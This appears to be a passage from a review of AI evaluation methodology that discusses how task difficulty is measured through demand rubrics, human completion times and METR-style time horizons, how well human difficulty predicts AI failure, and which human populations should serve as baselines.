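The "all features" row also includes entropy from four more models, the differences between the models, and details of the benchmark and the task description. Fitting the predictor another way raised the correlation for new benchmarks to 0.295. It still ordered pairs of tasks from a new benchmark correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an evaluator with a new benchmark would still have to run agents on it.

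These results look much worse than the AUCs of ADeLe and of Al-Haque and Johnson, but the test was also harder. Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC can easily mislead when it combines many agents and benchmarks. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, even though the predictor still had no information about which tasks within a benchmark were harder.

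The other two studies avoid the first problem by predicting one system at a time. They may still have the second, because a predictor can raise its score by identifying which tasks come from a hard benchmark or repository.

A large gap between predicted and actual difficulty could help reviewers find faulty items, including those that every model fails. Two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs described earlier, had almost the same predicted difficulty, close to the benchmark's average, but agents succeeded in 9% of attempts at one and 72% at the other. OpenAI's auditors had found that the first task's description left out necessary information. OpenAI had cited the second as an example of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the solution in training. But Krsteski and Meyer give only these two examples, and OpenAI had already identified the faults in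 both.

### How independent are the demands?

The argument for anchoring difficulty to task features is that a task's demands don't depend on who attempts it. This is true of the number of digits in a sum, but ADeLe's levels depend on people in several ways.

The levels rise in tenfold steps, as in the scale that Romero and colleagues later proposed. About one person in 10^(l−1) should solve an item at level l, so one in 10 at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Unlike counts, the scales share a common unit, since level 3 means one person in 100 for both logic and chemistry. Zhou and colleagues used education statistics as a guide for the knowledge scales and applied the same rule of thumb to the others, without measuring the shares.

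The levels therefore resemble the Angoff method, except that experts estimate success rates for all of humanity instead of for borderline candidates. As with that method, the experts may rank items correctly but misjudge how difficult they are. Romero and colleagues have since tried to recalibrate the levels with human test results.

The rule also limits how far the scales can extend beyond human ability. At level 10, one person in a billion should succeed, or about eight people alive today. At level 11, we would expect fewer than one person to succeed. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from level 5 to level 10 and above, for the hardest items. Any higher levels would need a definition that doesn't depend on the share of people who succeed.

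Two of the scales have further problems. Volume is defined by the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need, so it is an estimate of human completion time. Atypicality depends on what people have already published, so an item's level can fall once its benchmark spreads online.

People also chose which abilities to include. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden", partly because people must be able to understand them.

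Combining a task's demands into a single difficulty figure requires a weight for each demand, and all three studies learn these weights from AI systems' results. The weights determine whether the medical item, with level 5 in knowledge and 2 in quantitative reasoning, is harder than an item with level 3 in knowledge and 4 in quantitative reasoning. Al-Haque and Johnson fit their weights to one agent, and they note that an agent that searches files differently might be less sensitive to the size of the repository. Krsteski and Meyer's weights come from a particular set of 497 agents, and their entropy features also depend on the language models that produce them.

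Proponents have answers to most of these criticisms. Zhou and colleagues say that demand levels have no ground truth, that human raters are not a gold standard, and that a rubric should be judged by whether people can understand it and whether it predicts performance. They also estimate each model's abilities from its own results alone, so adding or removing other models does not change the estimates. By contrast, two studies that analysed many language models together found different numbers of underlying abilities, three in one study and only one in the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different models in the two samples.

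The levels have a human origin, but Romero and colleagues point out that many units began as conventions. The metre was originally defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but people can use it to measure any length. On this view, a scale can start from human performance and then stay fixed while AI systems improve.

The comparison with the metre supports the stability of the scale but not the spacing of its levels. We can check that two metres are the same length, but nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is the same size in logic as in understanding other minds.

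The argument from prediction is stronger. The ratings helped to predict success on new benchmarks, so they must capture something about what makes items hard for AI models. But this can't confirm the share of people that each level is supposed to represent. The prediction program sorts items by whether a demand is above or below some level, so it uses only the order of the levels. It would predict just as well if level 3 meant one person in five instead of one in 100.

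## Does difficulty for people predict difficulty for AI?

Human completion times, expert ratings and, to some extent, ADeLe's demand levels are based on human performance or judgment. An evaluator who applies them to AI assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI. Without that link, we could not use a system's success on tasks that take an engineer a day to predict its success on tasks that take an hour.

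Defenders of human anchors have two reasons to expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for AI. Harder tasks usually involve more steps, and each step gives a person or a machine another chance to make a mistake. Language models also learn from human writing, in which easy methods appear more often than hard ones. If these reasons are right, AI success rates should fall steadily as tasks get harder for people, and at a similar rate in every field.

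Sceptics expect people and AI systems to fail for different reasons. A medical student may forget a rare syndrome that appears many times in a model's training data, while the model misreads a scan that the student finds clear. If such cases are common, an item's difficulty for people should barely predict whether AI succeeds on it, and few items should be hard for both.

Both sides could be partly right, because AI success can fall on average as tasks get harder for people, while many individual tasks are far from that trend.

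### Evidence for a link

In METR's 2025 data, human completion time predicted AI success well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

This relationship is strong partly because the tasks range so widely, taking people from one second to 30 hours. If the slope and scatter stayed the same but the tasks differed in length by a factor of only 300, human time would explain about 50% of the variation. For tasks from 30 minutes to nine hours, it would explain about 20%. Human time can therefore be a good guide when comparing tasks that take seconds with tasks that take hours, but a poor guide to which of two half-day tasks an AI system will fail.

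Older models showed a similar trend outside software. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. They scored each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, as the percentage of people expected to fail it. For addition, they counted the carrying operations and used people's expectations to convert the count into a score. Correct answers became rarer as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for one family of models on addition.

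But models also made mistakes on easy items. Zhou and colleagues found almost perfect results only for GPT-4 on the easiest science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty level. The study based its difficulty scores on people's expectations, not on measured failures.

Newer models still fail some very easy tasks, and this affects their time horizons. METR's success curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR (2026) counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

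Recent results in mathematics also support the link. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that people solve with the help of programming. It measured human difficulty by how long after a problem's publication the five fastest solvers solved it. AI failed more often as these times rose, and the strongest models had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours.

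Holmes and Schmitt also tested a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that AI systems' search for a proof slows down much faster than people's as problems get harder. They measured AI effort in tokens, the word fragments that a model generates, and fitted the formula

tokens per correct answer = a × (human time)^b

Gowers's suggestion implies that b is above 1, but it was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model set-ups. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people twice as long needed only about 56% more tokens. However, the fit left out problems that a model solved less than half the time, where a search would be most likely to grow uncontrollably.

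### Exam questions

The link is much weaker on exams with results from real students. Li and colleagues used the answers of 21 models to estimate how difficult each item was for them, then compared this with its difficulty for students. In the table, an item counts as solved by nearly all models if at least about 90% of them got it right.

| Exam | Rank correlation between student and AI difficulty | Solved by nearly all models: all items | Solved by nearly all models: hardest third for students |
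|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

In the medical exam, an item that most students found hard was almost as likely to be easy for the models as any other item. In mathematics, items that were hard for students were clearly less likely to be easy for the models. Items were rarely easy for students but hard for the models. In each exam, at most 1.3% of items were among the easiest third for students but were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

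In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI on two exams, each with over 3,200 text-only items. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 99% of a set of 128 items that, on average, 22% of students got right.

Cirkel and colleagues also listed the items that at most 30% of students solved and the items that at least two leading models missed. The two lists shared only 12 items for the first exam and 40 for the second, but unrelated lists would have shared only about four and 20. The items that leading models missed were also harder than average for students, who got 56% of them right in the first exam, compared with 71% of all text-only items. Difficulty for students is therefore related to difficulty for models, but too weakly to predict which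 questions a model will miss.

Saturation probably makes the link between human and AI difficulty look weaker than it is. GPT-5.4 missed only about 16 of the 3,227 text-only items in the first exam, which leaves little evidence of which items are harder for AI. METR saw this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The time people took on a question predicted the success of the older GPT-4 Turbo fairly well, but only weakly predicted the success of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved most of the questions.

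But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the Cambridge reading test had the fewest items that nearly all models solved and still had a correlation of only 0.31. *RIDE* found a similar rank correlation of 0.34 in competition mathematics between human difficulty ratings and difficulty estimated from models' answers.

### How steeply success falls with task length

The link between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI can be too weak to support a time horizon. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do. Experienced workers reported how long each task takes and judged whether AI models' answers were usable without edits.

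Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. If the success rate at one task length was 60%, the predicted rate for tasks ten times longer was about 53%. It would be about 34% with the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data. In 11 of 22 job families, they found no statistically clear relationship between length and success. Some of these families had few ratings, but healthcare practitioners had 5,235.

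The relationship between human time and AI failure in Mertens and colleagues' data is too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful by METR's standard. METR requires the odds of failure to rise by a factor of at least 1.28 with each doubling of human time, for at least half of the models. The factor is about 1.8 for METR's software tasks, but the average slope in the Mertens data corresponds to about 1.08.

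A flat curve also makes doubling times misleading. On Mertens and colleagues' curve, the horizon doubles if success at a given task length rises from 60% to 62%. On the steeper curve from METR's data, success would have to rise from 60% to 67% for the horizon to double. This is how the office-work horizons could double every 2.7 months while the failure rate took more than two years to halve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates.

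They tested several explanations for the difference from METR's results. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve, and most individual models in their own data had curves about as flat as the average. Errors in the reported times could flatten a curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. That seems too large, since the spread of estimates by METR's own researchers implies a typical error of about a factor of two.

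Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, while office tasks are often open-ended. The prompts in their study also supplied all the necessary information. If a worker spends most of a day collecting figures and an hour writing them up, a model that is given the figures only has to do the writing.

### What "ten times longer" means

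METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task adds the same amount to its difficulty for AI. *BRIDGE (2026)* supports this on several benchmarks, where difficulty estimated from AI results rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. They fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. On groups of tasks left out of the fit, it predicted AI success better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though the difference was within the margin of error for most individual systems.

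If 30-minute tasks are barely harder than three-minute tasks, a small gain in ability is enough to extend an AI system's horizon from three minutes to 30. In the table's invented example, tasks of three minutes, 30 minutes and five hours have difficulties of 2.0, 2.3 and 4.6, and the probability of success follows the one-parameter formula from item response theory.

| System's 50% horizon | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 5-hour tasks |
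|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| 30 minutes | 57% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 hours | 93% | 91% | 50% |

The second system's horizon is ten times the first's, and the third's is ten times the second's, so the two improvements would look the same size on METR's chart. But the second system is only slightly better than the first at every task length, while the third is far better than the second.

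The real flat stretch mainly affects models from around GPT-4's time, whose horizons were two to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the flexible curve and the straight line give almost the same results. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or unusually steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than those in METR's data, and that the straight-line method would not reveal it.

They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than the improved horizons they had calculated did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

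### Typical tasks and random tasks

GPT-5 always solved some tasks that take people about two hours and always failed others, and other AI systems show the same pattern. If a system's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes people, its attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time in METR's data.

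Some of these differences come from how "messy" the tasks are. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for messiness, which includes features such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

Jonas Moss (2026) refitted METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Under this model, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which its success rate, averaged over all tasks of that length, is 80%.

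In an invented example, one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds: easy, typical and hard for the system. Its odds of success are 20 times higher on the easy kind than on the typical kind, and 20 times lower on the hard kind.

| Kind of one-hour task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 to 1 | 99% |
| Typical | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Hard | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Average of the three | | 65% |

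The system's typical 80% horizon is one hour, but it solves only 65% of randomly chosen one-hour tasks. This is because easy tasks can raise its success rate by at most 20 percentage points above 80%, while hard ones lower it by 63. To average 80%, it would need odds of success of about 17 to 1 on typical tasks. If halving a task's length doubles the odds, it reaches that level at about 14 minutes, which is its marginal 80% horizon. At 50% the two horizons are the same, because the gains on easy tasks exactly offset the losses on hard ones.

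A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. METR estimated this at about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but 0.8 minutes after accounting for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Moss argued that METR had overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold by describing only typical tasks.

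Thomas Kwa of METR and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that its figure is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including unusually hard ones, so the scatter already flattens the curve. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes typical tasks.

Barry built a similar model, and its marginal 80% horizons for leading systems were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the models disagreed because Moss treated estimated human times as exact, which makes tasks with underestimated times look extraordinarily hard for their length. Barry based the 80% horizons only on tasks with measured times. Moss's figure of 0.8 minutes is therefore probably much too low, but an employer who gives a system a random task still needs the marginal horizon.

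### Fields where the link changes or breaks

Tasks that take people the same time can also differ in difficulty for AI from one field to another. Among models available by March 2025, time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. This gap doesn't show that human time ranks computer-use tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. METR had only overall scores for these benchmarks, so it had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does for software.

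OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of failures on that benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. People click buttons with little effort, so clicking adds almost nothing to the human time. But models also did poorly on WebArena, which describes web pages to them in text, so inaccurate clicks can't explain the whole gap. The gap is even larger for physical work. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

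In tests of video understanding, METR could not calculate a meaningful time horizon because video length had little effect on accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. However, video length is a poor measure of how long a person would need to answer, since people can skip to the relevant part.

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. The success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with a job's price. Kwa had expected price to be a decent substitute for engineers' hours, and wrote in January 2026 that the reason for the lack of correlation was still unclear. A price can also reflect urgency or the client's budget, so this result is stronger evidence against using prices to estimate difficulty than against using measured time.

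### What models' internal activations reveal

Researchers can also look for information about difficulty inside a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, with difficulties estimated from students' results. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it began to answer. They then trained simple predictors, called probes, to estimate from these activations how hard each problem was for students and how often the model would solve it.

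The probes predicted difficulty for students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less accurately, at 0.40 to 0.64. The models therefore contain a good deal of information about what people find hard, even where that differs from what the models get wrong.

Difficulty for students and difficulty for the model became less correlated when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation between difficulty for students and the probe's prediction of difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.45 at the highest. At every setting, the probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than difficulty for students did.

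The gap between the two probes' accuracy is harder to interpret. A method that used only the words of the problem predicted difficulty for students with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, so much of the information about human difficulty is in the wording. Success rates for GPT-OSS-20B were noisy because they came from only five attempts per problem, which would make them harder to predict. But the results do show that a model can contain a good estimate of human difficulty without failing on the same problems as people. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that models write longer reasoning on problems that are hard for people, even when the models solve those problems reliably.

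### Explaining the mismatches

The build-up of errors over dependent steps could explain why difficulty for people strongly predicts difficulty for AI in programming and mathematics. A hard exam question, by contrast, may need only one obscure fact, and METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't need more steps either. But the build-up of errors doesn't explain why computer use is so much harder for AI than programming that takes people the same time.

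Memorized knowledge could explain the medical results, because facts that students struggle to remember may appear many times in a model's training text. The German exam items were not publicly available, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers, but they could have learned the medical facts from textbooks.

Cirkel and colleagues asked five language models to describe the mismatched items. In the first exam, items that were hard only for students tended to require explaining scientific mechanisms. In the second, items that were hard only for AI tended to require identifying the right next step in a clinical situation. Rare facts were not the main theme. These descriptions are only suggestive because language models wrote them.

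The evidence for perception is more direct, because some items in the same exams included images. Images multiplied students' error rate by about 1.2 and the error rates of three leading models by 3.8 to 23.5. The factor was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it made so few errors on text. Its accuracy still fell more than students' did, from 99% on text to 83% with images, compared with 71% to 64% for students.

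Training on tasks that a program can grade may be another cause. Kwa points out that developers can use any automatically graded task for training, so AI systems may do better on such tasks than on equally long work that needs human judgment. This could help explain the strong results in programming and mathematics. It is a less convincing explanation for the short horizons in computer use, because nearly all benchmark tasks are easy to grade.

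To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need measured human times and task-level AI results for the same tasks in many fields, including tasks that current models often fail. METR's list of useful experiments starts with task-level results for OSWorld, WebArena and two other benchmarks, which would show whether longer tasks in these fields are harder for AI.

Researchers could then change one feature at a time. They could replace an image with a full written description, supply the facts that a question depends on, or add steps that require no new knowledge. For each version, they would measure human time and AI success. If the written description removed most of the models' extra errors, perception would be the main cause of those errors. To test the effect of training, they could compare new tasks that a program can grade with tasks of the same measured length that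 only an expert can judge.

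## Which people should set the standard?

An evaluator comparing how difficult tasks are for AI and for people has to choose which people to use as the standard. That choice can decide whether a system counts as better or worse than humans.

GPQA, the dataset from which GPQA Diamond comes, has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%. A system that scores 50% is therefore well above the skilled outsiders but well below the experts.

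Few people could reach even the 65% on their own, because it combines the scores of biologists, physicists and chemists who each answered questions in their own field.

The Diamond subset contains 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those validators would therefore score 100% on it, but Romero and colleagues cite an expert average of about 70%.

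### The people behind familiar human scores

The gap between groups is even wider on MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports that workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, got 34.5% right. It also estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, without having experts take the test. The researchers used the 95th-percentile score on the real exams that supplied the questions, such as about 87% for US medical licensing, and made an "educated guess" where they had no data. The estimate therefore describes a hypothetical person who is near the top in every subject, including medicine and law.

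*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports how a few university students did on 20 random problems from MATH, the larger dataset from which MATH-500 comes. One who disliked mathematics solved eight, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Twenty problems are too few to measure even these two people well. On the whole dataset, the first could plausibly solve from 19% to 64%, and the medallist from 68% to 99%.

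Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, object that such convenience samples can't support reliable conclusions about any wider population. They give another example from GSM8K, whose creators wrote that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, although no representative sample of students had taken the test.

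A 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations and called for more rigor and transparency. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, cite the review as evidence of widespread problems: small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of items, and results without any estimate of uncertainty.

A group's label can also be misleading. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Among native-speaking crowd workers, self-described experts in English scored 68.5% and the others scored 69.0%. Local students with expertise in English scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The paper suggests that the recruitment site did not make clear that expertise in English meant linguistics. An evaluator who relied on the site's label would have concluded that expertise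 makes no difference.

Even within one study, "human" can refer to several kinds of people. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI systems on games and visual puzzles, uses these human references:

| Benchmark | Source of the human reference |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten first-time players per game, from 486 members of the public |
| GameWorld | One computer science graduate student, the less experienced of two |
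| AI GameStore | The median player of each game, from 106 people recruited online |
| BabyVision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree |

### The case for each population

The broadest standard is everyone alive, which gives every field the same reference. If lawyers set the standard for legal questions and chemists for chemistry questions, we can't say whether a given legal question is harder than a given chemistry question. We could if we compared the share of all people who would solve each one. Romero and colleagues add that evaluators could still place narrower groups, such as students, on a scale based on the world's population.

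They also acknowledge that "all humans" includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so this standard could be easier for an AI system to match than one based on healthy, educated adults. The difference matters less for a logarithmic difficulty scale than for claims about the average person. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. If 40% of people aged 15 or over can solve an item and no younger children can, 30% of the world's population can solve it. On a scale where each level represents a tenfold drop in the success rate, including the children raises the item's difficulty by only about an eighth of a level.

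*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high school diploma. The comparison would cover ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues want a wide range of people, but argue that real-world tasks need knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and through formal education.

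For each ability, they would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. They say that a system above the median on all ten abilities would match the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but the system might outperform a different half of the sample on each one. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but still less than half.

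Working professionals are a better standard than average adults for claims about jobs, because employers want to know how a system compares with the people who would otherwise do the work. METR's baseliners are professionals for this reason. But professionals vary widely in skill, and Kwa and colleagues note that their baseliners know less about the project than a company's ordinary engineers, which makes tasks look longer, and are probably more skilled, which makes tasks look shorter.

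Showing that AI can outdo the best people in a field requires comparing it with top specialists. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments in AI research, recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to its tasks. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *TasteVal* paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

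A baseline set by the best attempt becomes harder to beat as more people try. If each specialist has a 30% chance of an excellent result, the chance of at least one excellent result is 51% with two specialists and 83% with five. An evaluator who uses this standard should say how many people attempted each task.

Top specialists are also hard to recruit. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which most teams were about half undergraduates and half experts, who could include PhD students, although all-expert teams would have been better. Most participants came from Boston's mathematical community, which has few specialists in analysis, a major branch of mathematics. The teams' scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the leading specialist in each problem's subject would do.

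### Familiarity with the project

Inside a company, the alternative to an AI system is often someone who already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues compared such people, the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories, with outside contractors. They used five real issues (requests for changes) from the repository and split one in two, making six tasks. They had times from both groups for four of the tasks.

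| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues put the difference at 5 to 18 times. The data are limited, and some comparisons are inexact. The contractor's solution to issue 8 still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, and the contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version.

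AI results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11, for example, required simple comments in ten files. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed it in all of their roughly 30 combined attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but less so for a 93-minute one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons correspond better to the work of someone new to a project. But contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models had that knowledge and struggled with the wider codebase.

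The contractors' extra time varied much less than the ratios, from 64 to 93 minutes, as we would expect if each contractor needed over an hour to get to know the code, regardless of the task. If that took 80 minutes, a job that takes a maintainer five minutes would take an outsider 17 times as long, but an eight-hour job would take only 17% longer.

METR's checks on SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume some familiarity with the code, fit this explanation. Contractors without that familiarity took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated to take under 15 minutes. On two problems estimated to take one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, which is within the estimated range. However, the developers who made the estimates may have been worse at judging short tasks.

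Whether familiarity saves a fixed amount of time or a fixed proportion matters for long horizons. METR's latest results put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, measured by how long tasks take people new to the project. If familiarity saves a fixed 80 minutes, the horizon would still be almost 39 hours for people who know the code. If it makes people about 12 times faster at every length, which is the geometric mean of the four ratios, the horizon would be just over three hours. Long projects may well fall between these extremes, because maintainers can also draw on their memory of past bugs and their knowledge of the organization's priorities throughout the work.

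### Estimating difficulty for the whole world

Nobody has tested a representative sample of all living people. Romero and colleagues tried to estimate what such a sample would score, using item success rates from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 10 and 14
- ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests, taken mostly by students and other young adults
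- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of people aged 40 to 69
- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 US and UK residents answered.

A language model receives an item, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. It estimates what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for differences in age, education, health and language. In one PISA item, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a given formula, and 19% solved it.

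The estimated share, p, determines the item's difficulty:

difficulty = −log₁₀(p)

The walking item has a difficulty of 0.72 for the PISA pupils. If the language model estimated that 8% of the world's population would solve it, its difficulty would be 1.10.

Romero and colleagues tested the method by giving five language models the success rates of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asking the models to predict the rates for everyone who took the test. The table compares these predictions with using the subgroup's rates unchanged.

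| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, language models | 3 to 4 percentage points | 12 to 16 points |
| Average error, unchanged rates | 7 points | 13 points |
| Correlation with actual rates, language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with actual rates, unchanged rates | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models clearly reduced the error. On TIMSS, only two of the five models had a smaller error than the unchanged rates, and all five had a lower correlation. The comparison is rough because the figures for unchanged rates are averages of separate results for each subgroup, but it gives no evidence that the models' adjustments helped on TIMSS. Results for PISA were between the two, with errors of 9 to 11 points.

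The TIMSS predictions were especially poor for some countries. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster dominated by Western and English-speaking countries, but only 0.02 for one that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method's reliability falls predictably with cultural distance rather than varying at random. Most people live outside the West, so the method is least reliable for much of the population whose results it has to estimate.

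The language models also gave very different estimates of the world's success rate. For 57 TIMSS cases, DeepSeek's world estimates differed from the pupils' actual success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, and the other four models' by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. We can't tell which were closest to the truth, because nobody knows the world success rate for any of these items. The tests included no small children and probably few adults who had never been to school.

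Errors as small as those on ICAR would be serious for very hard items. If the true success rate is 60%, an estimate of 63% changes the difficulty by only 0.02, but if the true rate is 0.1%, an estimate of 3.1% lowers the difficulty from 3.0 to 1.5. The average error in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of accuracy for very hard items, where evaluators of advanced AI need accuracy most.

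Romero and colleagues used their world estimates to recalibrate the demand levels in ADeLe, whose rubrics originally assumed that each level divides the share of people who succeed by ten. The new factors range from 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume. Moving from level 1 to level 5 would divide the share by about 670 for knowledge, but only by about nine for quantitative reasoning. The low figure may be due as much to the estimates and the shortage of very hard test items as to the scale itself.

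### Using a representative sample

Fang and colleagues' method, PATCH, compares AI only with populations that took the test, so it doesn't need a language model to fill in for missing people. Their case study uses eighth-grade mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, a test taken by nationally representative samples of pupils in 56 countries and education systems.

Item response theory estimates the items' difficulties from the pupils' answers. The language model then answers the same items, and its answers place it on the pupils' proficiency scale. For example, if pupils' proficiency is normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a model that scores 600 does better than about 84% of them. In the case study, this approach led to different conclusions from ordinary benchmarking.

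Because PATCH compares models with a well-defined population, its results support only narrow claims. They can show how a model compares with eighth-graders in Japan or Ghana, if they took the test, but not with adults or with children who are out of school. The test items also need to be hard enough for the model, because the maximum likelihood method that Fang and colleagues use gives an infinite estimated proficiency to a model that answers everything correctly. The items are public, so a newer model may have seen them in training.

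### Matching the people to the claim

The right population to set the standard depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. For dangerous abilities, it may be novices rather than experts.

| Population | Example of a claim it can support |
|---|---|
| All living people | Fewer than one person in 100 could solve this logic puzzle. |
| Educated adults | The system remembers instructions better than a typical high school graduate. |
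| Working professionals | The system can prepare accounts that would take a newly hired accountant a day. |
| Top specialists | The system designs better experiments than leading researchers in the field. |
| People familiar with the project | The system will save our maintainers time on bugs in their own code. |

Basing a task's difficulty on how long it takes the wrong group of people can make an AI system look far more useful than it is. If an agent fixes a bug that would take a contractor 80 minutes, it seems to save more than an hour. But a maintainer might fix the same bug in five minutes, and METR's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to review each solution. The agent would then save the maintainer about a minute and a half, and only if its solution was correct.

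## How failed attempts and task selection bias the measure

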